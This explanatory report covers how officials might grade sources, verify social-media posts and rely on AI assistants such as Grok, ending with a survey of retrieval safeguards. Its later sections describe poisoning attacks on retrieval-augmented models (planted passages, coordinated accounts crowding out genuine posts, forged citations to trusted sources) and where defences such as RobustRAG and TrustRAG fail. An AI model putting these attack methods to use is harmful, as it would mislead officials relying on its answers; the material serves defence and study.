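The best-known failure to grade a source properly helped justify the invasion of Iraq. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The BND would not let American officers question him. It sent its own accounts of the interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball.

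The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, reported in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence on mobile biological laboratories came from a source code-named Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had passed on his reports without trying to establish whether he was truthful. Secretary of State Colin Powell cited four human sources when he described the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003, so the claim seemed well corroborated. But the DIA had labelled one of the other three a fabricator nine months earlier and had not withdrawn his report.

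American analysts received reports that had passed through two intelligence services, and could easily have extended their trust in those services to the man who was the original source. An official who trusts Grok, or the Pentagon portal that supplies it, could make the same mistake by extending that trust to an unknown account on X.

Curveball's stories were also detailed, which made them persuasive. Tucker argues that detail should have had the opposite effect, because a detailed claim from a single source is less likely to be true than a vague one. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 60 per cent chance that Iraq had some biological weapons programme and a 2 per cent chance that it had truck-mounted laboratories of the kind Curveball described. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the first figure to 82 per cent but the second only to about 6 per cent.

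This argument assumes that the likelihood ratio is fixed, which isn't always right. A detail that a liar would be unlikely to guess, such as a serial number that inspectors later find, makes a source much more credible. But somebody has to check the detail, and a trained engineer can invent plausible ones. In 2011 al-Janabi told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

### What American analysts must write

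Congress responded to intelligence failures before the commission reported, passing a law in 2004 that required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of their analysis. ODNI issued its first analytic standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current text dates from January 2015, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Later amendments mostly concern training and the office that handles complaints.

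ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) requires analysts to describe in words what affects the quality of their sources, rather than prescribing the letter and number grades. These factors include a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and possible deception. Analysts must also separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider other plausible explanations. They should draw on all relevant information available and identify critical gaps. An answer grounded only in posts from X would fall well short of these standards unless the analyst also looked elsewhere.

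The directive also assigns a percentage range to each term for probability. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95 to 99 per cent. These ranges would help the minister, who can't tell how likely a mutiny is from a phrase such as "social media reporting indicates". But the terms can mislead a reader who ignores the stakes. On the earlier figures, the probability of a mutiny after three unanimous posts was 11 per cent, which is "very unlikely" but more than twice the level at which the ministry should move its staff out.

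The likelihood of an event is different from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A note about ten posts that probably all copy one resident might read: "There is almost no chance that the garrison has mutinied. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have reports from only one platform and know nothing about the people who wrote them." The minister would learn much more from this than from "The garrison has mutinied".

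Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to describe a source, in the main text or the citation, where its quality matters to a particular judgement. For secret and diplomatic reports, the description must come from the original document, and analysts must explain any substantial change to it. For public sources, analysts may write their own description, which is unavoidable because a post on X, for example, doesn't come with a description of its author by someone who knows them.

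Neither directive was written with chatbots in mind, and Directive 203 doesn't mention AI. ODNI addressed AI in a separate standard on open-source material, ICS 206-01, which it signed on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that the standard covers how agencies cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. According to Pangea Research, a small research site, the original 2017 version had no citation requirements for AI, and the new one adds them for generative AI.

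According to Babel Street, a company that sells open-source intelligence software, the rules require an author, title, date and web address for each source, even a single tweet. Each source also needs a short account of what affects its quality or credibility. Babel Street's example of a citation for AI output names the tool and the prompt.

If the official's citation contained only those two items, a colleague who asked Grok the same question might not get the same ten posts. The citation would also need to list the posts and include copies in case they were deleted. It would need to say whether anyone had read them, because an analyst could otherwise cite an AI answer correctly and know no more about the mutiny than the minister does.

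These rules also don't cover everyone who uses the assistants. Directive 203 applies to the intelligence agencies and to designated parts of other departments. Most users of GenAI.mil do routine administrative work, so they can generally put an assistant's answer in a note without following any of these standards.

### How officers use the grades

Researchers began testing the letters and numbers in the 1960s and found that officers rarely used most of them. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Of those that did, 87 per cent had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. These results survive in a summary in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975).

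Good sources usually report true things, so matching grades are not necessarily a mistake. The high share of B2s also accounts for much of the 87 per cent. But half of the reports not graded B2 also had matching grades, so the officers probably weren't judging the source and the claim separately. The more serious problem is that about three-quarters of all the reports were graded B2, so the grade gave the reader very little information.

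Irwin and Mandel, in a 2019 critique that Tucker quotes, call B2 an "accountability sweet spot" because it makes the information look valuable without making the officer look overconfident. An assistant trained on old reports to assign grades would probably learn to favor B2 too.

In a later study, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers taking an intelligence course gave with their instructors' answers. The officers differed from the instructors about half the time on credibility, but much less often on reliability. A flow chart that broke the decision into simple questions did not help.

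Samet tested how officers interpret grades that someone else has assigned. Thirty-seven army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the system before, stated the probability that a report was true given its grades. They repeated the tasks two weeks later. Their answers ranged from 40 to 80 per cent for "fairly reliable" and for "possibly true". An officer who grades a report C3 may therefore mean something quite different from what the officer reading it understands.

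Participants also gave the claim's grade far more weight than the source's. When choosing between a report with a better source and one with a more credible claim, they preferred the more credible claim 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. On average, they gave a report from an unreliable source a 75 per cent chance of being true if other sources had confirmed it, but gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source only a 38 per cent chance.

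Giving confirmation more weight than a source's record is mostly sensible, because genuinely independent confirmation is better evidence. But it makes a 1, the grade for a confirmed claim, the most valuable grade for an adversary to obtain, and a hostile government with twenty accounts can produce what looks like confirmation. Powell's four sources also appeared to confirm one another.

Ten of the 37 officers treated the two grades as independent, as the Army manual told them to. The other 27 assumed that good letters go with good numbers. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly judge the two separately. In more recent experiments with small groups of intelligence analysts, Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that analysts were less consistent when judging the same grades twice if the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, but did not find that they gave the claim's grade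 more weight. The inconsistency is a problem for the system because conflicting grades are the main reason for having two scales.

### Whether a rough grade is better than none

The system's defenders can reply that even a rough grade makes somebody ask who the source is and what else supports the claim. Nobody at the DIA seems to have asked these questions properly about Curveball, and the assistant in the port city doesn't check either point.

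Samet's own results partly support this defence. The officers disagreed about probabilities but largely agreed on which grades were better. The average correlation between two officers' rankings of the 25 combinations was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than 80 per cent of the officers blamed any problems on the people using the scales rather than the scales, although Samet thought the data suggested the scales were at fault.

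An official with forty reports and time to check five needs only agreement on their ranking, but deciding whether to move staff out of the port city also requires knowing whether the probability is above or below 5 per cent. The officers who graded three quarters of their reports B2 showed that asking a question doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

Samet wanted to replace both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, and to keep each source's record separately. Irwin and Mandel also recommend numerical probabilities. They want the people who collect information to work more closely with analysts, and to revise their judgements as new information arrives. They also want analysts to consider questions that the letter grade leaves out, such as whether the source saw the event or is relaying someone else's account, and whether anyone changed the information along the way.

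Tucker's more basic objection is that the code doesn't explain how to combine the grades. He uses the terms of Bayes' rule, treating credibility as the probability of the claim before the new report and reliability as the strength of the report. An analyst needs both to work out how likely the claim is now, but the code only lists them. For instance, no rule settles whether a B3 is better than a C2. Samet's officers gave B3 an average probability of 67 per cent and C2 an average of 74 per cent.

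A number would be clearer than a letter, but not necessarily more accurate. An assistant could print "73 per cent" beside the mutiny report as easily as "B2", and the official would be no better off unless somebody had checked that about 73 per cent of such reports turn out to be true. Samet recognised that this would be very hard even with trained officers.

### Grading the port-city answer

Suppose the duty official wants to grade the sentence "Multiple accounts on X report a mutiny at the garrison". The Admiralty Code expects one source, but this claim has passed through four links, each of which could have distorted it or left something out:

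| Link | What a grade would have to cover | Who could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Whether this person could see the barracks and has been right before | Somebody who knows the account |
| The platform | Whether X shows posts from all sides and whether the account's real owner wrote the post | X, and outside auditors in part |
| The retriever | Whether the ten posts fairly represent what people have posted | The agency, by testing |
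| The model | Whether the summary matches the ten posts | The agency, by testing, or anyone who reads the posts |

Tucker multiplies the chances that each link passes the information on correctly, as one would for hearsay. Suppose the chances are 0.5 for the account, 0.95 for the platform, 0.8 for the retriever and 0.9 for the model. The product is about 0.34, so information from the barracks would reach the official intact only about a third of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why an excellent model can't make up for a doubtful account. The calculation assumes that the links fail independently, but SpaceX controls three of the four, so one decision by its owner could affect all three.

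The retriever and the model are easier to test than human sources. Tucker notes that a person has seldom made enough similar reports for anyone to calculate a meaningful success rate, whereas an agency can ask an assistant a thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon. It could then use the results to grade the retriever and the model. That grade would stop being valid if the company changed the model, the search or the system prompt, so the agency would have to keep testing.

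Nobody in the ministry has dealt with the account before, so its letter is F. There is nothing to compare its claim to, so the number is 6. A strict grader might give the claim a 5, because a mutiny conflicts with all earlier reports, which described the garrison as loyal. This is a weakness in the code, because the first true report of a surprising event will get a poor grade, and surprising events are the ones officials most need to hear about.

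Ten F6 posts do not add up to a B2. A B requires a record of reliable reporting, which none of the ten accounts has. Tucker calls it a fallacy to rate a source as more reliable because other sources agree with it, and an adversary can exploit this fallacy by making several bad sources support one another. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, agreement can justify a higher reliability rating, but only if unreliable sources report at random, which a government's paid accounts do not. A 2 requires earlier reports of sufficient quality as well as quantity, and the official knows nothing about the quality of these posts.

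The mistake would also be large. The officers in Samet's study on average gave a B2 report an 81 per cent chance of being true, while ten posts that all copy one resident support a probability of about 3 per cent.

F6 posts can still be useful evidence. Tucker gives the example of two people who each admit to guessing a seven-digit number. If they have had no contact and both give the same number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so the analyst should look for something that led them both to it. Similarly, two unknown accounts that independently name the same battalion, gate and minute would be strong evidence. Agreement that there was a mutiny is much weaker evidence, because an account can only affirm or deny one. By Tucker's arithmetic, seven independent sources must agree on a yes-or-no question before the probability of accidental agreement falls below 1 per cent.

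All of this depends on the sources being independent, which an F grade doesn't establish. One operator can also have twenty accounts post the same battalion, gate and minute. The official should therefore leave the posts at F6 and try to find out where each account got its details. If two belong to residents on opposite sides of the barracks who don't know each other, the claim's grade could change from 6 to 1 while both accounts remained at F.

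### Sources without a handler

The Admiralty Code works best when a case officer knows the source and can ask how they learned something, set a test question, and notice when their answers change. The BND had this kind of access to Curveball, but the Americans who relied on him did not. Nobody has it to an anonymous account. An official could message the resident on X, but that might put the resident in danger if their government watches the platform.

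An account's record is also less secure than a person's, because someone else can take over the account without its followers noticing, whereas a handler would notice if a different man came to the meeting. The man in Pakistan who renamed 31 hacked accounts could have inherited whatever grades their previous owners had earned.

Even if an account never changes hands, its owner can build trust in order to abuse it. Tucker warns that an adversary can supply a stream of true but unimportant reports and then insert one damaging falsehood. An account that had accurately reported ferry delays and power cuts in the port city for a year might seem to deserve a B. That record would be some evidence of the owner's access to the city, but little evidence of whether they would lie about a mutiny. A grade should therefore apply to a source on a particular subject, as a good handler's usually does.

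The number of posts also makes grading slow. If an official took five minutes to examine each account, the 24 matching posts from the first hour would take two hours, and 200 would take almost 17. Software could do some of this faster. Tucker cites a 2014 proposal to grade tweets automatically by measures such as an account's follower count, posting frequency and number of grammatical mistakes, but objects that it would favour articulate and influential conspiracy theorists. It would also penalise a frightened resident typing in a second language.

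A ministry could do much of this grading in advance. Its embassy could keep a list of local reporters, dock workers and shopkeepers whose posts had proved accurate, with notes on what each was in a position to see. X's search tool can already restrict a search to chosen accounts, so the assistant could check these first. The official would get fewer posts, most of them from people with a known record, but would still need another way to assess a stranger who lived opposite the barracks.

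## How open-source investigators verify a post

Other people can sometimes check a post even when it comes from a stranger with no track record. Suppose that at 1.40 a.m. on 3 September an unknown account posts a 30-second video of soldiers carrying rifles out of a gate, with the caption "The garrison is mutinying now". The official can't judge how reliable the stranger is, but the video shows a place, a time of day and other details that other people may also have recorded.

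Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can find or buy, such as posts, satellite images and ship tracks. Their fullest manual is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. It is meant for war-crimes and human rights cases, which can take years, so an official who must decide quickly will have to skip parts of it.

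Before investigators look at any posts, OHCHR tells them to find out which platforms people in the area use and who is missing from them. It also suggests working out what would count against a claim as well as for it. An official who followed this advice would search for "barracks quiet" as well as "mutiny", and would check whatever messaging app residents prefer to X.

### Checking one video

The official should save the post first, because it may disappear. For use in court, OHCHR's minimum is to save the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. The official should also save the video file and record its hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the file. Changing even one frame produces a different hash, so a colleague can later confirm that nobody has altered the saved copy. The hash can't show whether somebody altered the video before posting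 it.

The official next searches for the first upload. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information* (2019), a guide for journalists, treats provenance as the most important of its five checks. The *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017), from the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, gives particular attention to old footage with a new caption, a common problem in breaking news. The official can run still frames from the video through a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures across the web. Finding nothing older is only weak evidence that the video is new, because the original may have been deleted or circulated in private groups. For this reason OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online".

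The account's history may show whether its owner is where the video implies. This one has posted photographs of the local ferry for two years, so the owner probably lives in the city, unless somebody has bought or hacked the account.

To find where the video was filmed, the official looks for features that a map or satellite image would also show. The video shows two gateposts, a water tower behind them and a cargo ship at the quay. They line up as they would for somebody standing across the road from the barracks, so this is the right gate. Geolocation is better at refuting a caption than confirming one, because a match doesn't rule out a staged scene, an old video or an AI animation of a real photograph. In March 2023 Russia's foreign ministry shared a video that supposedly showed a Ukrainian soldier abusing a Russian-speaking civilian. Bellingcat's *Separating Fact from Fiction on Social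 Media in Times of Conflict* (2023) recounts how investigators placed it deep inside Russian-controlled territory.

Shadows help to fix the time. The height of the sun above the horizon follows from

tan(sun's height) = object's height / shadow's length.

A gatepost 3 metres tall casts a shadow of 6.4 metres when the sun is 25 degrees above the horizon. At 35 degrees north in early September, that happens at about 7.40 a.m. and 4.20 p.m. solar time. The shadow points east, so it was afternoon. The soldiers therefore left the gate at least nine hours before the post appeared, and the word "now" in the post is wrong.

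If hundreds of people had seen armed soldiers leave in daylight, somebody would probably have posted about it before dark, even if one frightened resident waited nine hours. The shadows also fit both 10 April and 2 September, because the sun follows almost the same path on those dates. The rumour of a mutiny last spring began on 10 April. Weather records don't distinguish the two dates, because both were dry.

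Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so the ship in the video can help date it. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) recommends MarineTraffic for tracking ships and Flightradar24 for tracking aircraft. The ship named on the hull was in port from 9 to 11 April and in another ocean on 2 September. Crews can switch off or falsify these signals, so the official might also buy a satellite image of the quay taken on 2 September. Even so, the video is most likely genuine, shows the right gate and is nearly five months old.

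| Step | What X can supply | What must come from elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the item | The post, replies and video | Storage that the agency controls | A saved copy with a hash |
| Find the first upload | Earlier posts with similar words | Reverse image search, other platforms | Nothing older |
| Examine the account | Its past posts | The owner's accounts on other sites | Probably a local person |
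| Fix the place | Other videos of the gate | Maps and satellite images | The barracks |
| Fix the time | The time of posting | Sun tables and weather records | About 4.20 p.m., in spring or late summer |
| Find a record made by someone else | Very little | Ship or flight tracks, satellite images, local media, a phone call | Around 10 April |

All the evidence that exposed the false caption came from outside X. An assistant that could search only X would have found a local account with a plausible history and a video of the right gate.

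Discrediting the video doesn't show that the garrison is loyal. If the other nine posts rely on it, they lose their support too, but a resident who saw something tonight is no less credible than before. The official still needs somebody to telephone a hotel opposite the barracks or the local radio station. With staff in danger and a threshold of 5 per cent, the official may be right to start moving them before anyone answers.

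### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Many X users skip these steps and ask Grok whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. A September 2026 revision, titled *Fact-checking using AI*, reports 1,555,275.

The revision is also why later papers give different figures for Grok's accuracy. In the earlier version, which used a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. The figures to use are those from the revised version, which covers 188 posts and uses three professional fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per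 cent among the fact-checkers.

Without the human baseline, 57.9 per cent sounds terrible. But nobody can agree reliably with people who disagree with one another. Suppose that every post is simply true or false, and that each fact-checker is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two of them then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For this to equal 59.3 per cent, p must be about 0.72. An assistant that is always right would agree with such a fact-checker only 72 per cent of the time, and Grok, which agreed 57.9 per cent of the time, would be right about 68 per cent of the time. The real ratings seem to have included a middle category, so these numbers are only illustrative.

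The baseline doesn't prove that Grok is as good as a professional. With 188 posts, the margin of error is around 7 percentage points, and Grok may make different mistakes than people do. The sample was also limited to posts that somebody could rate afterwards, with time to look. However, Renault and colleagues found in the earlier version that the Grok models available to developers did better than the public bot, and an agency would be more likely to use those models.

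Wrong answers on X usually reach few people, but an assistant could still retrieve them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, 17.8 per cent of them requests for verification, and found that the replies typically had small audiences.

### Checks that borrow from other people's checks

During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined 312 replies that Grok gave to users who asked about it. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 per cent of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also misread the writing in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport".

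Asking the model more than once might have revealed the problem. If each reply independently had a 31 per cent chance of accepting the video, three replies would have conflicted about 64 per cent of the time. But three matching replies would have proved little, since they would all have come from one model.

The note was visible by 2.39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. It cited the note 67 times, and its accuracy improved, although a few replies still called the video real. The improvement came from finding somebody else's answer, not from getting better at examining video. Such an answer may not exist in the first hour of a mutiny.

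Reliable outside sources can also mislead an assistant that uses them carelessly. DFRLab found that Grok repeatedly accepted another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, partly because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN were reporting real strikes. Those reports made such damage plausible but didn't confirm this footage. An investigator would have looked for the same buildings in other people's pictures. Grok did better with a false story that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently replying that it could not verify the claim.

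A similar mistake is to accept a report about a record without checking the record. In 2025 NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24 data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six wrongly said that it did. Grok's account on X made the same mistake.

These results concern models from 2025, but the pattern continued in the 2026 war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok still missed some manipulated material and got other cases right by citing fact-checkers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has a good way to test whether models can check a post without relying on a published fact-check. Since February 2026, its reporters have questioned Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their own findings, so the models cannot copy them. The models have made multiple errors, such as wrongly placing footage in Iran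 or Israel.

Models check claims more reliably when they are given a selection of relevant evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had already rated. They concluded that models need such evidence even when they can reason at length and search the web. A ministry could supply it for long-running disputes, but probably not for an hour-old rumour.

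Grok also usually does not identify its sources. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 per cent mentioned unnamed reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. The median answer took 59 seconds, much faster than an investigator, but most answers would give an official no source to check.

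### What a Community Note can add

Community Notes are slower and much rarer. X displayed one on only 3.3 per cent of the posts that users had asked Grok about. When a note appeared, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

A missing note is therefore almost no evidence that a post is true. Among posts that Grok judged true, 98.4 per cent had no displayed note, compared with 93.0 per cent of those it judged false. If Grok's verdicts were right, the absence of a note would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of a post being true. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and readers saw none of them. If the resident's account of the barracks is accurate, the official will never see a Community Note confirming it.

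AI programs now write some of the notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built one that searched X and the web and wrote a note only if it judged the evidence sufficient. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. Raters also tended to consider them more neutral and better sourced.

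This is the most encouraging result for an assistant that checks posts, and being able to write nothing probably helped the program. But raters judged whether notes were helpful, which is not quite the same as whether they were accurate. The program's advantage was smaller for posts with images or video, and little or none for AI-generated content. It did especially well on health, where authoritative sources exist. X let it write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, which would be too late for the first answer about the garrison.

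Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that AI's share of the notes X displays as helpful rose from an average of 11 per cent in December 2025 to about 18 per cent in early January. It also describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted. If Grok relies on notes that other AI programs wrote after searching X, the result could be circular reporting, though this has not been documented so far.

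### Placing a picture

Assistants are more useful for working out where a photo was taken, but test results go out of date quickly. In August 2025 Bellingcat compared 24 models on holiday photos, in a test that GIJN republished as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode did best. Grok 4 was only slightly better than Grok 3, and GPT-5, which placed a Dutch beach in France, was worse than an older OpenAI model. Most models confidently named a wrong place at least once.

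Georgia Tech researchers later tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini and reported 90 per cent accuracy for the best of them, against 96 per cent for expert human players, though the models' explanations were vague or missing. The Tow Center at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten press photographs of news events and asked for the place, date and source of each. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* concludes that such tools often get these wrong. Ten pictures are too few to rank the chatbots, and all of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* compares Claude models with human players on 6,000 photographs, but this kind of test measures how close a guess is to the right place, not whether a caption gives the right date.

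Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, compared the improvement up to April 2025 to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). The work goes faster, but a person still has to check the result. Geolocation suits this division of labour because a place is hard to find but easy to confirm. If an assistant suggests the barracks gate, the official can compare the gateposts and water tower with a satellite image in a few minutes. If it reports that the ship was in port on 2 September, the official should check this against the ship's track.

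## Which technical safeguards remove which fault

An official can't investigate ten posts by hand every time a question comes up, so developers have built safeguards into the retriever and the model. Most of these safeguards work only on the posts that X has already supplied, so they can stop an assistant from counting one report ten times but can't add information from residents who never posted.

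### Grouping posts by origin

The most direct remedy for copying is to find posts that share an origin and show the model one from each group. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with claims about invented people, so that the models had no background knowledge of them. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21 per cent of the lies after one report and 90 per cent after three identical copies from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent after a single report, so removing copies could do little to protect it.

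They then simulated a stream of reports in which each lie had one original and ten copies. Showing four models only the earliest report from each detected group lowered their acceptance rate for lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and for truths by at most 4.2 points on average.

Grouping copies with their originals is the hard part. A standard detector that compares runs of five words linked 92 per cent of lightly edited copies to their originals. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent, and each missed copy looks like a new source. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

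Another detector ignores the wording and looks for new details. It lists the names, places, dates, numbers and quotations in each report and calculates

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report.

The method treats the later report as a copy if the novelty is below 0.4. It caught 81 to 91 per cent of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. The rate fell to 74 per cent when the rewriter added invented details, and the method caught only 17 per cent of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same agency story or other source.

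The detector would probably work less well on posts than on articles. It automatically treats a report with no names or numbers, such as "The garrison has mutinied", as a copy. Two residents on opposite sides of the barracks could therefore count as one source, while an operator could make twenty accounts look independent by having each invent a different street and time. Metales and colleagues also call it an open problem when sources agree on a lie without copying one another.

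Grouping records incorrectly can give a source too much or too little weight. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the text the same and changed only how they divided it into records. In four small models, splitting one source into four records increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. Some of the effect came from the extra formatting around each record. Once they had equalised the formatting, the effect was at most about 13 points.

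Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule can always recover the origins from text alone, because different origins can produce the same words. Ten posts saying that the garrison has mutinied could come from ten residents or one operator. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as the IP addresses that X holds.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to count each source once, but this can make a good model worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources, along with the figures needed to calculate the correct probability. In one version, the three reports from each source made their errors independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without help. When the prompt told them to count only the earliest report from each source, they did so, and their answers were typically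 about 21 percentage points off. The same instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when each source's reports were pure copies. A model should therefore count once when nine people repeat one resident's account, but not when three reporters from one radio station each went to look at the barracks.

### Answering from each post separately

When all ten posts are in the same prompt, one planted post can discredit the other nine by calling them outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by showing the model one passage at a time. The model answers from that passage alone or says that it doesn't know. Software then counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model then answers the question using only the remaining keywords.

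The guarantee is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question and a simple vote. If an attacker has planted b passages, the result is safe whenever

lead of the winning answer among the honest passages > b.

Suppose one of ten passages is planted and the nine genuine ones split six to three. The leading answer is ahead by three, so the planted passage can't change the result, whatever its content. If three passages are planted and the genuine ones split five to two, the attacker can force a tie. If five are planted, the result isn't guaranteed even when all the genuine ones agree.

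RobustRAG, using ten passages and a small model called Mistral-7B, correctly answered 71 per cent of questions about recent news when there was no attack. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38 per cent of the questions, whatever one planted passage contained. Against PoisonedRAG's texts, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from 80 to 15 per cent. The models are old, but the voting argument doesn't depend on their age.

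Later systems combine the evidence in other ways. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares the separate answers in pairs and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. *RADAR* (2026) also looks for contradictions between answers from single documents. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how each document shifts the internal activity of a separate model, and discards the outliers. Shen and colleagues prove their main guarantee for attackers who control at most a fifth of the documents, or two posts out of ten. *RAGSentinel* requires that planted documents make up less than half of the total.

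These systems all protect the majority view. In the first hour of the mutiny, with four genuine posts and twenty coordinated ones, the campaign fills at least six of the ten places. It wins every vote, and a filter that removes outliers would probably remove the residents' posts. If there were 40 genuine posts and the ten were chosen at random, the campaign would still fill at least half the places about 19 per cent of the time. Thatomits the possibility that some genuine posts don't count as votes. A post about a quiet evening on the quay may lead the model to output "I don't know", and RobustRAG leaves such answers out. Xiang and colleagues point out that when false passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone.

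Filtering can also discard too much. TrustRAG is a defence that groups similar documents and removes suspicious ones. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports a test of it on questions about fictional events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91 per cent of the documents, and accuracy fell from 29 to 6 per cent. A mutiny that began an hour ago is a similar case, because the model knows about it only from the posts.

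### Weighting posts by reliability

A system can also give more weight to sources with a good record. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate that record without human fact-checkers. Every source starts with the same weight. The system answers a set of test questions from each source's documents, takes the weighted majority answer to each question as correct, and scores each source by how often its answers agree. It repeats this with the new weights until they settle.

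Weighting sources by how often they agree with the majority works if most of the weight belongs to sources that are right. But if one operator runs 20 of the 24 accounts, those accounts win the first vote and get perfect scores. A resident who disagrees with them on half the questions gets about half the weight of a coordinated account, so the method strengthens the campaign. An agency could avoid this by scoring sources on questions whose answers it already knows from elsewhere, but an operator could still earn a good record before lying about the mutiny.

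Search rank is another possible signal. Shen and colleagues use it to break ties, reasoning that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to push pages to the top. That reasoning doesn't apply well to X, where coordinated accounts can like one another's posts and the owner sets the ranking formula.

Attackers can also make false claims appear to come from a trusted source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a method that reorders documents using preset reliability scores, but it leaves testing against forged source labels to future work, and the method did worse than ordinary ranking on some searches. *CiteShade* (2026) studies an attacker who controls one document and tries to make the assistant cite a different, trusted document for a false answer. The official might then see a claim the ministry never made, with a link to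 the ministry's own post.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the content of the evidence. Its system scores each item on how directly it addresses the claim, whether the people, dates and places match, how reliable its source looks and how much factual content it has. It gives little weight to items that merely quote a rumour, which would help with the nine posts that repeat one resident. On X posts that had attracted conflicting Community Notes, the system reached 86 per cent accuracy. However, the notes had refuted about 81 per cent of the posts in the dataset, so answering "refuted" every time would have done nearly as well. When refuted and non-refuted posts count equally, its accuracy was 64.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

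### Refusing to answer

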